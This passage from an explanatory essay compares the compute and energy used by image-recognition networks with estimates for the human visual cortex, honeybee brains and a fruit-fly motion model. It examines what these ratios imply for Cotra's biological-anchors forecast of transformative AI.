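| Spikes reaching synapses in the whole brain | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ a second | 50 to 5,000 | 2 |
| Task share | 1% to 100% | 5 to 500 | 2 |
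| Multiplications by zero | count all, or skip up to 98% | 500 to 25,000 | 1.7 |
| Region | V1 by neuron count to the whole visual cortex | 150 to 5,000 | 1.5 |
| Images per second | 60 to 3 | 80 to 1,700 | 1.3 |
| Unit | FLOP, or MACs mistaken for FLOP | 500 to 1,000 | 0.3 |

The first two rows overlap, since the choice of test largely determines which network to use. The test row is the better guide to the real uncertainty, because nobody has to use a network larger than the test requires.

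Replacing EfficientNet-B2, which recognises a single object, with EfficientDet-D7, which also locates the objects in a scene, would reduce the ratio from 500 to between 1 and 2. But finding every object may also use more of the visual cortex than naming one.

The estimate for the brain changes most if we assume that every neuron in V1 requires as much compute as the seven-layer network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate one cell. Even CoAtNet-7 would then use about 100,000 times less compute than V1, but later, smaller models of single neurons make this assumption hard to defend.

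The choice of a published estimate for the brain's compute can change the ratio just as much. The estimates that AI Impacts collected range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. With the lowest estimate, V1's 1% share is 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, so even EfficientNet-B2 would use twice as much compute as V1.

AI Impacts also estimates the brain's compute from traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a computer can follow links through a large network of data, rather than from vision networks or an assumed number of FLOP per spike. It puts the brain at between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Eight supercomputers managed about one or two billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. If brains have a similar balance between communication and arithmetic, the whole brain would perform between 9 × 10¹⁵ and 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If V1 accounts for 1% of that, CoAtNet-7's ratio would be 1.7 to 65, so the network would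 use more compute than V1, whereas it uses less in the worked example. But AI Impacts hasn't investigated whether brains and supercomputers have a similar balance, and there is no obvious reason they should. Communication might take far fewer resources in a brain, where synapses sit next to the cells they serve.

Combining all the extreme values would be misleading. If we use the test row in place of the network row and ignore the rows for units and zeros, the ratio ranges from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to nearly 2 × 10⁶, or more than 11 orders of magnitude. Reaching either end would require every input to be wrong in the same direction.

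A rough way to allow for this is to treat the errors as independent, square each row's width in orders of magnitude, add the squares and take the square root. This gives a total width of just under five orders of magnitude. Taking the middle of each of the same six ranges on a logarithmic scale gives a compute ratio of about 3, so the combined range is roughly 0.01 to 750. The middle value is far below the worked example's 500 because that example used the easiest test and the highest possible task share, both of which raise the ratio.

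The calculation assumes that all six ranges are equally likely to contain the true value, which is doubtful. It also treats the region and the task share as independent, although a larger region probably includes more unrelated work. And the middle value depends on where each range ends. For example, the arguments for counting shared visual processing support a task share well above the 10% the calculation uses. With a task share of 70%, the middle value would be about 20.

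Even if the test and the image rate were agreed on, estimates of the ratio would still span nearly four orders of magnitude. All of that range would come from differences in which brain region is counted, what share of it is assigned to the task, and how much computation is attributed to synapses.

### Comparing watts

Zarncke's table also lists power use, with 0.18 watts for V1 and 13 watts for CoAtNet-7 at ten images a second, about 70 times as much. Counting the network's operations in FLOP raises its estimate to 26 watts, more than 140 times V1's power.

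The figure for V1 looks like an estimate, since it is 0.9% of the 20 watts usually given for the whole brain, about the same as V1's share of the brain's volume. The 13 watts are also an estimate, which Zarncke got by dividing the network's compute by an assumed 2 × 10¹² FLOP per joule (a joule is one watt for one second).

An energy comparison doesn't require converting spikes into FLOP, which is the most uncertain step in the compute ratio. The task share and the choice of network are still problems. At the efficiency Zarncke assumed, EfficientNet-B2 needs 0.01 watts for ten images a second, an eighteenth of the power V1 uses.

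But energy use depends on the chip as well as the network. If a manufacturer doubles a chip's efficiency, the same program uses half as much energy without having become any better at recognising objects. With both ratios written as the brain's use divided by the network's:

energy ratio = compute ratio × (chip's FLOP per joule ÷ brain's FLOP per joule)

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 20 watts, the brain performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, 25 times as many as Zarncke's chip. The energy ratio is therefore 25 times lower than the compute ratio. A network could use one-twentieth as much computation as V1 and still use slightly more energy because its hardware is less efficient. The factor of 25 is as uncertain as the estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s used to calculate it.

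Desislavov and colleagues estimate a network's energy use by dividing its FLOP by the chip's peak speed per watt, which assumes the chip works at full capacity. Nvidia rates its H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and up to 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. Its successor, the B200, performs about 2.2 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, so Zarncke's figure is reasonable for a recent chip at its peak. At 30% utilisation, a common assumption for training runs, the H100 would perform about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule if it still drew full power.

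Another method adds up the energy of the individual operations. *NAVIR* (2026), a paper on speech recognition for robots, uses 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each MAC on an older, 45-nanometre chip. *Learning Neuron Dynamics within Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) uses 4.6 picojoules for the same generation of chip. The difference is 0.9 picojoules, which is the figure both papers give for an addition, so *NAVIR* seems to have counted the multiplication in each MAC but not the addition. Its method also leaves out the energy for fetching numbers from memory, which can be substantial.

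| Chip | FLOP per joule | EfficientNet-B2, 10 images per second | CoAtNet-7, 10 images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm, 4.6 picojoules per MAC, arithmetic only | 4 × 10¹¹ | 0.05 W | 120 W |
| H100 at 30% utilisation | 4 × 10¹¹ | 0.05 W | 120 W |
| H100 at its peak | 1.4 × 10¹² | 0.014 W | 37 W |
| B200 at its peak | 2.2 × 10¹² | 0.009 W | 23 W |

EfficientNet-B2 uses less power than V1's 0.18 watts in every row, and CoAtNet-7 uses over 100 times more. Even for energy, the choice of network matters far more than the choice among these chips, because the two networks differ by a factor of 2,600 and the chips by a factor of about five.

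Hardware that works more like neurons can change the energy per operation too. In a spiking network, units send pulses like a neuron's spikes, so the chip only has to add. By *NAVIR*'s formula, a spiking network whose units fire 10% of the time uses about 40 times less energy than an ordinary one. But the formula leaves out the number of time steps, and a spiking network usually processes each image several times. With the four steps that *Learning Neuron Dynamics within Deep Spiking Neural Networks* uses for ImageNet, the saving shrinks to about tenfold.

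That paper calculates about 14 millijoules per ImageNet image for a spiking version of ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. At ten images a second this is 0.14 watts, close to V1's power. An ordinary ResNet-34 needs about 3.6 billion MAC per image, or roughly 17 millijoules at 4.6 picojoules each, so the spiking version saves less than a fifth of the energy. Both energy figures are calculated from operation counts, and a real chip would use more.

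*More than MACs* (2025) objects to comparing a chip's total power with the brain's 20 watts, as people often do, because the hundreds of watts an H100 uses mean little until divided by the amount of work it does. At 30% utilisation, an H100 could in principle run EfficientNet-B2 on about 150,000 images a second, using 5 millijoules for each. V1 uses 18 millijoules per image at ten images a second, but it can't recognise anything without the rest of the brain, which keeps running whatever the person is looking at. If we count the brain's whole 20 watts, each image takes 2 joules, slightly less than the 2.6 joules CoAtNet-7 uses at the efficiency Zarncke assumed.

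## Repeating the comparison with honeybees

A honeybee has only about a million neurons, so researchers can give the bee a task that networks also do and compare a network's compute with that of a large part of the bee's brain. Carlsmith's method for estimating the human brain's compute gives about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for the bee's brain, close to what EfficientNet-B1 uses to classify ten images a second.

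Eleni Shor tested Ajeya Cotra's claim of rough parity between bees and vision networks, and estimated that a bee uses about 1,000 times as much compute as a network that does a similar task somewhat better. Counting the network's operations layer by layer removes most of that difference, but choosing a smaller network restores most of it.

### How bees sorted pictures

Shor took the bees' results from an experiment that Shaowu Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. A bee flew into a maze of three chambers. In the first chamber it saw a sample picture with a hole in the middle, and it flew through the hole into the second. From there it could look through a transparent screen at four more pictures on the far wall of the third chamber. Sugar water was behind the picture that matched the sample, and the researchers counted the first picture the bee landed on as its answer.

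The pictures showed star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. During training, the correct picture was identical to the sample. After about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees chose it 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers then made the correct answer a different picture from the same category, so a bee that had just seen one landscape had to choose another. The bees still chose correctly about 60% of the time, although nobody had trained them to match categories.

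Surprisingly, the bees did no better with identical pictures. Shor attributes this to poor eyesight. She estimates that a bee's eye has a resolution of about 100 by 100 pixels, and that each picture covered only about 20 by 20 pixels from where the bee made its choice. If she is right, the 60% result reflects how well bees could see in the maze more than how well they can sort pictures into categories.

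The task may also have been easier than it looks. Zhang and colleagues showed that the bees weren't relying only on colour or brightness, but didn't identify which features they used. The bees may have looked for a horizon, for example, since all the landscapes had one. In *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task*, Guiraud, Roper and Chittka (2018) filmed bees doing a different task, which seemed to require the concepts of "above" and "below". The bees made it much simpler by inspecting parts of each pattern one after another.

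Another laboratory has also found evidence that bees can match pictures. In *Learned Use of Picture Cues by Bumblebees*, Thompson and Plowright (2016) ran a similar test and found that bumblebees used a photograph to choose the matching target from four more often than expected by chance.

### Shor's calculation

To test the network, Shor needed small pictures and few examples, so she chose CIFAR-FS, a set of 100 categories with 600 photographs each, all 32 by 32 pixels. Networks train on 64 of the categories, and researchers keep 20 others for the final test. In the five-way one-shot version, the network sees one labelled photograph from each of five unfamiliar categories, then decides which of the five a new photograph belongs to. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

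The network comes from Lee, Maji and colleagues (2019), *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization*. It is a ResNet-12, a small relative of ResNet-50. It turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier then assigns each list to a category. The network scored 72.8% on this test, or 72.0% when trained without some extra categories. Shor estimated that the bees' 60% with four choices was equivalent to about 55% with five. The network was more accurate than the bees, although she thought the bees' pictures were a little harder because the two kinds of flower look alike.

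She estimated the bee's compute from its million neurons and billion synapses. For spikes at synapses and for the processing that decides whether each neuron fires, she used middle values from Carlsmith's ranges for human neurons:

10⁹ synapses × 0.3 spikes per second × 10 FLOP = 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s

10⁶ neurons × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10¹⁰ FLOP/s

The total is 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Shor counted only the mushroom bodies, which she understood to do most of the bee's visual processing and learning. They hold about a third of its neurons, so she used 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. She also assumed that a bee takes five seconds to choose:

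4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s × 5 seconds = 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

She put the network at 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per photograph, which gives a compute ratio of 1,000.

The bee's figure is very uncertain. The ends of Carlsmith's ranges give the whole bee brain anything from 2 × 10⁸ to 10¹² FLOP/s, and Shor wasn't sure that the values for humans apply to insects. Counting only the mushroom bodies probably makes the figure too low, because an insect's optic lobes process signals from its eyes before the rest of the brain receives them, and the network also has to start from raw pixels. Counting the whole brain would triple the ratio.

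### Recounting the network's operations

Shor didn't know how to calculate the network's compute from its layers, so she estimated it from a figure for ResNet-18, a related network with 18 layers. She started with 5 × 10⁸ FLOP for an image of 112 by 112 pixels, then reduced it in proportion to the number of layers and pixels. She acknowledged that a direct count would probably be more accurate.

Lee and colleagues give enough detail to make that count. Their ResNet-12 has four blocks, each with three convolutional layers of three-by-three filters, and the maps halve in width and height after every block. For a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, the formula for convolutional layers gives:

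| Block | Map size | Output channels | MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32 × 32 | 64 | 77 million |
| Second | 16 × 16 | 160 | 142 million |
| Third | 8 × 8 | 320 | 147 million |
| Fourth | 4 × 4 | 640 | 147 million |

Together, the blocks use 514 million MAC. Small connections that carry each block's input past its three layers add about 9 million, for a total of roughly 520 million MAC, or 10⁹ FLOP. The same layer sizes imply 12.4 million weights, the number *Rethinking Generalization in Few-Shot Classification* (2022) lists for this network.

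The network therefore uses about 50 times as much compute as Shor estimated, and the compute ratio falls from 1,000 to about 20.

Her shortcut failed mainly because the two networks handle resolution differently. ResNet-18 shrinks the image to a quarter of its width and height before most of its layers. ResNet-12 starts at full resolution, so at the same stage it applies its filters at 16 times as many positions. Her starting figure was also very probably in MACs, which accounts for another factor of two. Most of the rest comes from ResNet-12's wider layers. *Constrained Few-shot Class-incremental Learning* (2022) notes that this version of ResNet-12 has more weights than ResNet-18 despite having fewer layers.

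But this ResNet-12 is more accurate than the comparison requires, and Lee and colleagues list results for much smaller networks. One of them, a prototypical network, gives a new photograph the label of the example it most resembles. It scored 55.5%, almost exactly Shor's estimate for the bees. It has four convolutional layers with 64 filters each and needs about 14 million MAC, or 2.8 × 10⁷ FLOP, for a photograph of this size. That is close to Shor's figure for ResNet-12 and gives a ratio of about 700.

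The small network is a good enough match for the bees if their 60% reflects how well they can categorise pictures, but ResNet-12 is the better match if they would have done much better with a clearer view. Shor believes the bees' pictures were harder, which also favours ResNet-12.

The calculation counts only one photograph for the network, assuming it has already processed the examples. A bee has to look at the sample and the four choices, so a network doing the same task would process five pictures. Counting all five would divide the ratio by five, whichever network is used.

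### How long a bee takes to choose

Shor's five-second estimate is partly a guess. Each test lasted ten minutes, during which about ten bees made about two visits each. If only one bee was in the maze at a time, a visit took at most 30 seconds on average. Shor assumed there were gaps between visits and choosing took up only part of each visit, then picked five seconds "somewhat arbitrarily".

The ratio is proportional to this time:

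| Network's work | FLOP | Ratio at 1 second | Ratio at 5 seconds | Ratio at 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shor's estimate for ResNet-12 | 2 × 10⁷ | 200 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| ResNet-12, one picture | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 4 | 20 | 120 |
| ResNet-12, five pictures | 5.2 × 10⁹ | 0.8 | 4 | 23 |
| Four-layer network, one picture | 2.8 × 10⁷ | 140 | 700 | 4,200 |
| Four-layer network, five pictures | 1.4 × 10⁸ | 28 | 140 | 850 |

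Thirty seconds is too long, since it includes entering the maze and any time the maze was empty. One second would be short for a bee that has to fly between chambers and inspect several pictures. Five seconds is a reasonable middle value for the whole choice, but not all of that time goes into vision. In a related experiment, reported in *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee*, bees had to remember a pattern while they flew along a metre-long tunnel.

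These ratios therefore aren't directly comparable with the ones for people, which allow a tenth of a second per picture. At that speed, Shor's figure for the bee comes to 4 × 10⁸ FLOP per picture, less than half of what ResNet-12 uses. Nobody has shown that bees can recognise pictures that fast, but the comparison with people would also favour the network far more if it included the time someone took to walk up to a photograph and point to it.

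### What the bee's brain is also doing

Shor thinks her comparison is unfair to bees mainly because it ignores their other abilities. A bee also uses its eyes to judge distance and detect movement, and in the maze it had to fly as well. She counts all of the mushroom bodies' computation as picture matching because she didn't know how to separate out the rest. If the true share for matching pictures were 10%, the ratio of 20 would fall to 2, and at 1% it would fall to 0.2. But as with the visual cortex, much of the processing behind other abilities may also be necessary for recognising pictures, which is a reason to doubt that the share is very low.

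In other experiments that Shor cites, bees learned to tell Monet's paintings from Picasso's, to recognise photographs of particular human faces, and to sort abstract shapes by symmetry with about 85% accuracy.

A specialised network should also beat an animal on the network's own test. Lee and colleagues trained their network on tens of thousands of similar practice tasks, with five labelled examples per category instead of one. The bees had practised only with identical pictures. The network's advantage partly reflects this extra preparation, which its inference compute doesn't include.

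Bees also needed far fewer examples than the networks. Shor considers their ability to learn more impressive, although evolution may have given them useful knowledge about natural scenes. She suggests that a bee's learning during its lifetime resembles the learning some AI models do while running, without any change to their weights. If so, some of the bee's computation in the maze went into a kind of learning that the network doesn't do.

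Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, also objected in a comment on Shor's post that a bee might recognise the right picture 90% of the time but fly to it only 60% of the time, because it sometimes wants to do something else. He doubted that the network would work on very different images, such as stylised drawings.

Shor had applied her factor of 1,000 to Cotra's forecast of transformative AI. Shah thought the factor should be about 50 times smaller for that purpose, so he roughly guessed that a transformative model would need 20 times less compute than a human brain. The recount of ResNet-12 also gives 20, but this is a coincidence. Shah was allowing for the bee's wider abilities and for how much generality a transformative model would need, and he took Shor's network figure as given. Applying his adjustment to the corrected ratio of 20 gives 0.4, which would mean that the model needs more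 compute than the brain. Applying it to the small network's ratio of 700 gives 14.

### A network built from a fruit fly's wiring

All these estimates rely on a rough count of the bee's synapses and on guesses about how much computation each one does. Researchers can check such guesses more directly in the fruit fly, because they have complete neuron-by-neuron wiring diagrams, or connectomes, of both the larval and adult brains. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* (Nern, Lösche and colleagues, 2024) also uses the fly's wiring to inventory its visual system.

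*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) used earlier maps of parts of the optic lobe to build a working model of how flies detect motion. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, joined by 1,513,231 connections. The maps determined which neurons connect and roughly how strong each connection is relative to others of the same type. That left only 734 unknown numbers, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds.

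The researchers set those numbers by training the model to detect movement in clips from an animated film, without using any recordings of neural activity. They trained 50 versions and compared the model neurons with real ones from 26 earlier studies. The versions' median prediction was correct for all 32 cell types known to prefer either brightening or darkening. The models also predicted that the fly's known motion detectors, the T4 and T5 cells, respond to particular directions. Versions with the right wiring but random values for the unknown numbers predicted light and dark preferences well but direction preferences poorly.

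This success supports using simple models for at least some neurons. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and passes the result on if it exceeds a threshold. If each connection takes one MAC per time step, the model needs 1.5 million MACs per step. This comes to 1.5 × 10⁸ FLOP/s at the 20-millisecond steps used in training and 6 × 10⁸ FLOP/s at the 5-millisecond steps used in some later tests.

Per neuron, that is between 3,300 and 13,000 FLOP/s. Shor's estimate for the bee is also 13,000 per neuron, so her figure is at least plausible for an insect. However, the fly model has only about 33 connections per neuron, while her estimate uses 1,000 synapses per neuron, which weakens the agreement. Several synapses often link the same two cells, and a model can combine them into one connection, but that may not explain the whole difference.

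Estimating an insect's compute from its spikes is also a problem because many neurons in the early part of the fly's visual system send continuously varying signals instead of spikes. Lappalainen and colleagues therefore update every connection at every time step. Doing the same for each of the bee's billion synapses 50 times a second would take 10¹¹ FLOP/s, about eight times Shor's figure for the whole brain. This is probably too high, since it counts every synapse separately and some of the bee's neurons do fire spikes.

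The researchers also trained an ordinary convolutional network on the same motion task, to estimate how low the error could go. If it uses all 414,666 of its weights at each of the model eye's 721 positions, 24 times a second, it needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. That is nearly 100 times as much as the fly model uses with 20-millisecond steps. But the fly model also needs a small additional network to translate its neurons' activity into the required answer, which takes about 5 × 10⁸ FLOP/s. With that included, the convolutional network uses about 20 times as much as the fly model.

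The compute ratio here is therefore well below 1, the reverse of Shor's result for bees. But Lappalainen and colleagues had no reason to keep the ordinary network small, and one that used much less compute might match the fly model's accuracy. The fly's circuit also evolved to detect motion, whereas a bee has no natural reason to match photographs in a maze.

The model covers only motion, so it can't provide a ratio for recognising objects. It also leaves out chemicals that change how circuits behave and electrical connections between neurons. Its simple neurons work partly because many cells in the optic lobe are small, whereas the human cortex has large, branching neurons. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) identifies six other types of fly neuron that seem to detect the orientation of edges, an early step in seeing shapes. Seung inferred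 this from their connections alone, so it still needs testing in living flies.

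## Judging what the ratio says about machine learning's efficiency

The compute ratios calculated so far range from below 0.1 to 1,000 or more, mostly because people choose different tests and networks. People have drawn at least four conclusions from them: that modest compute is enough to recognise objects, that networks and brains are about equally efficient, that networks are more efficient, and that the figures are uninformative because the task share is a guess.

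### How much compute is enough

EfficientNet-B2 roughly matches the trained annotator on ImageNet's five-guess test with about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per image, so that much compute is enough for that test. This conclusion doesn't depend on any estimate of the brain's compute, so it would hold even if every estimate for V1 were wrong by a factor of a million.

Dividing V1's compute by EfficientNet-B2's gives a ratio of up to 500, but the ratio doesn't show how close either is to the minimum compute the task requires. EfficientNet-B2 uses 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten images a second. The ratio would be the same whether the best possible program needed 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, so that the network used twice the minimum, or 10⁷ FLOP/s, so that it used 2,000 times the minimum.

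The claim also applies only to recognizing LAION-C's distorted images. The networks that matched people on that test used up to about 10¹² FLOP per image, and nobody has a comparable figure for everything people do with their eyes.

### Cotra's case for rough parity

Cotra needed a stronger claim for her forecast of transformative AI because most of her anchors assume that a transformative model would need roughly as much compute to run as a human brain uses.

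In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) centres her estimate for a transformative model on 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times her figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. She explained the difference to the interviewer Daniel Filan in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). A transformative model could do without some of the brain's abilities, which might cut the compute tenfold, but she expected the network designs of 2020 to be a couple of orders of magnitude less efficient than what evolution had produced.

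The second adjustment is based partly on comparisons between other technologies and their natural counterparts. Eyes resolve more detail than cameras and take less energy to make. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but cost far more to produce. Rohin Shah's summary, posted under Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines*, also cites an analysis by Paul Christiano that found human-made devices are generally 100 to 1,000 times less energy-efficient than natural ones.

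Cotra also compared AI models with animals whose brains do a similar amount of computation. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, uses about as much compute as a bee's brain, and she thought it reasonable to call the two about equally sophisticated. Her claim that vision models match bees was the same kind of comparison. She considered these comparisons subjective, so she widened the standard deviation of her estimate by two orders of magnitude.

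The energy comparisons are weak evidence about algorithms, because energy use also depends on the hardware.

### Checking her estimate against vision

If the designs of 2020 were 100 times less efficient than evolution's, a vision network doing the same job as a piece of cortex should have a compute ratio of about 0.01. The worked example for V1 used the same 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain as Cotra did, so its ratios offer a check:

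| Human-level test | Network | Ratio, task share 100% | Ratio, task share 1% | Task share at which the ratio is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, five guesses | EfficientNet-B2 | 150 to 500 | 1.5 to 5 | 0.2% to 0.7% |
| Ordinary trained labeller | CoAtNet-2, probably | 10 to 30 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 3% to 10% |
| Best labeller | EVA-02 | 0.4 to 1.4 | 0.004 to 0.014 | 70% or more |

The ratio falls to 0.01 only on the hardest test with 1% of V1's computation counted. All the other figures are more favourable to networks than Cotra's central guess, some by a factor of more than 10,000. If vision were typical, a transformative model would need less than 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. But the table makes the networks of 2020 look somewhat better than they were, because CoAtNet-2 and EVA-02 came out later.

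Cotra expects most networks to use between 1 and 100 FLOP per weight in each forward pass. In a footnote, she says the networks above that range are usually pure image models, which she thinks are less representative of a transformative model than language models or models trained by trial and error. For example, a vision transformer that cuts an image into 256 patches uses nearly every weight 256 times, so it needs about 500 FLOP per weight.

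Zarncke's estimate for the whole brain, 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, is eight times Cotra's central estimate for the brain and close to her figure for a transformative model, though he thought it was "pretty low" compared with her numbers. His estimate can't support parity between machine learning and the brain, because he assumed that CoAtNet-7 and V1 do equal amounts of computation.

These comparisons are better at catching very large errors. Cotra reasoned that if training a transformative model took ten billion times as much compute as she estimated, the models of 2020 should have been far less capable than even a fruit fly. If it took ten billion times less, they should have been as capable as primates. Shor took a similar view of her bee result. She had expected bees to be more efficient but found the network more efficient by a factor of 1,000. She still concluded that the evidence broadly supported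 Cotra's framework, because estimates of the brain's compute are uncertain by two orders of magnitude. If a thousandfold difference counts as agreement, the comparison can't distinguish parity from a large advantage for networks.

### Whether a high ratio means better algorithms

Drexler's conclusion about raw capacity concerns hardware, but people can easily misread it as a claim that networks use better algorithms than brains do.

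A high ratio might only mean that the brain was also doing other work. The last column of the table shows how much other work would be needed to remove each network's apparent advantage. For EfficientNet-B2 to be no more efficient than V1, object recognition would have to take up less than 1% of V1's computation. That seems implausibly low, especially if the share includes the processing that all visual tasks need. For CoAtNet-2, a share of 3% to 10% would remove the advantage, and several arguments for a low share imply figures in that range.

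The comparison is therefore still informative for the five-guess test, even though the task share is a guess, because the task share can't account for the whole advantage there. On harder tests, it could. The estimate for the brain may also be wrong. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is ten times too high, all the shares in the last column become ten times larger, and EfficientNet-B2's share rises to between 2% and 7%.

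Even if the task share is right, a high ratio could reflect the brain's redundancy, its continuous learning or the network's extra practice at the test rather than a better algorithm. Bees, for example, would presumably have evolved much smaller brains if they only had to match pictures, as they did in the experiment. The network's FLOP count can still be correct, but it is risky to expect the same advantage on tasks where a machine also has to learn as it goes or handle unfamiliar situations.

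### The argument from networks that predict the cortex

Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, argues that trained networks and brains develop similar or even equivalent circuits when they learn from similar data. His main evidence is that networks trained on photographs can predict activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), and that language models can predict activity in the brain's language areas. He estimates that vision takes up about 10% of the computation in most brains. Since the cortex has much the same structure throughout, he expects the methods that worked for vision to work for movement, navigation and the brain's other functions.

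Cannell estimates that training one large vision transformer took about 10²¹ operations, the same as his estimate for a monkey's visual cortex. This is closer to an argument that the two are equally efficient, although people cite it as evidence that networks are more efficient.

His evidence from IT has weakened since he made the argument, because Linsley and colleagues found that the most accurate networks are no longer the best at predicting IT activity. How well a network predicts that activity is also weak evidence about how much compute IT uses. EVA-02 and the much smaller MobileNetV3 predict it about equally well, so we can't use their predictions to judge which network's compute is closer to IT's.

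Cannell accepts that comparisons with whole brains are harder, partly because hardly anyone has funded a serious attempt to build a system with a cat's abilities. He expects hardware to match the brain first and software to do so later.

### From one task to general ability

The compute ratio varies enormously between tasks, and some tasks, such as mental arithmetic, reveal almost nothing about general ability. Shor wanted a task artificial enough that bees would have little inherited knowledge of it, but natural enough that their brains wouldn't be hopeless at it. She chose learning new categories from a few examples, partly because a machine that can learn new tasks quickly could go on to do valuable work. She admits that the theoretical case for this choice is not very strong, and that she made it mostly because researchers had tested both bees and networks on the task.

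Every comparison of this kind is biased because nobody can calculate a ratio for a task until some network can do it. Before AlexNet, for example, no network came near a person's accuracy on ImageNet, so nobody could have calculated a ratio for it. An average over the tasks that have a ratio leaves out everything machines still can't do, which makes them look more efficient than they are.

Shah reduced Shor's factor of 1,000 to 20 largely because a transformative model would need a broader understanding of the world than an image classifier. The case for lowering the factor is convincing, but the comparison with vision can't be used to check how far to lower it.

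### What it means that the ratio keeps changing

Shah explains that Cotra couldn't simply set a model's compute equal to the brain's, because that method would have given the same answer in 1980 as in 2020, as if algorithms hadn't improved in 40 years. The conversion from brains to networks therefore depends on the year.

The brain's compute cancels out when we divide one year's ratio by another's, so the 18-fold rise between AlexNet and ShuffleNet doesn't depend on what V1 does or on the task share. The rise therefore measures progress in algorithms, which researchers can measure just as well without comparing networks to the brain.

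The year when networks became as efficient as the brain is much harder to identify. If inference compute halves every 15 months, as it did for networks matching AlexNet's accuracy, changing the assumed task share from 1% to 100% shifts the date by more than eight years, before counting any uncertainty about synapses or firing rates.

A forecaster can also count the same progress twice. Cotra's framework estimates how much compute a transformative model would need with 2020 algorithms, then lowers that estimate each year as algorithms improve. Someone who replaced her conversion factor with a ratio based on a 2026 network would have to start those reductions in 2026, because the ratio would already reflect earlier progress. Shor avoided this problem because the network she used dates from 2019.

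### What a factor of 1,000 does to a forecast

Moravec based his forecasts on the compute needed to run a brain-like program. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), computers reached the speed Moravec had projected for 2010 in 2008, and his estimate for the brain was within a factor of 100 of Cotra's. But there was no human-level AI in 2010. Cotra could answer that Moravec had ignored training, which takes vastly more compute than running the finished program. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, concluded more harshly that Moravec had no good reason to assume a human-level machine would need the same processing power as a brain.

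In Cotra's framework, the compute needed to run a model affects the forecast through this formula for training compute:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP the model uses while it takes in as much data as a person does in one second. H is the horizon length, roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped or hurt. P is the number of weights, and K × P^α is the number of stretches of experience of length H that the model needs for training. Shah gives Cotra's central value for α as 0.8. Cotra assumes that P grows in proportion to F, so training compute grows as F^1.8. A model that needs a tenth as much compute to run therefore needs about 1/63 as much to train.

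Shor divided Carlsmith's range for the brain by 1,000 and put the result, 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, into Cotra's model without changing anything else. This moved the median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2035. She advised readers to make a much smaller change and tentatively suggested 2045. Shah also arrived at about 2045 with his factor of 20.

The formula roughly explains why the date moved by 15 years. The middle of Shor's range is 10¹² FLOP/s, which is 10,000 times lower than Cotra's 10¹⁶ because Cotra assumed that networks might be less efficient than brains. This lowers the training compute by a factor of about 16 million. Cotra expected effective compute, meaning the amount available multiplied by improvements in algorithms, to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. At that rate, growing by a factor of 16 million takes 13 years.

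The next table repeats this calculation for the other ratios from the bee comparison. The last column uses growth of 10.7 times a year, which is closer to the actual rate after 2020.

| Basis for the ratio | Brain's compute ÷ model's | Model, FLOP/s | Years earlier at 3.6× a year | Years earlier at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's central estimate | 0.1 | 10¹⁶ | 0 | 0 |
| Recount of ResNet-12, with Shah's adjustment | 0.4 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2 | 1 |
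| Small network, with Shah's adjustment | 14 | 7 × 10¹³ | 7 | 4 |
| Shah's guess, or the ResNet-12 recount unadjusted | 20 | 5 × 10¹³ | 7 | 4 |
| Shor | 1,000 | 10¹² | 13 | 7 |

This is only approximate, because Cotra's growth rates slow down over time and the formula covers only the three anchors that scale up existing kinds of network, which have about 65% of the weight. But every ratio from the bee comparison gives an earlier date than Cotra's central estimate. Even changing the ratio by a factor of 10,000 moves the date by only 13 years at the growth Cotra expected and by seven at the faster rate.

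### How well biological anchors held up

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's method in the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting rough limits on AI timelines. It is reasonable to use the vision comparison the same way, since it is much better at ruling out extreme values than at giving a central estimate.

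Most readers nevertheless remembered the median of 2050, which now looks too late to many forecasters. Cotra had moved it to 2040 by 2022. Scott Alexander's review of the forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), credits her with predicting that AI would improve mainly through more compute, and with coming close on how fast companies would increase their spending. The largest error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. She expected training efficiency to rise by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI later estimated that it rose by about 200% a year, or a factor of three.

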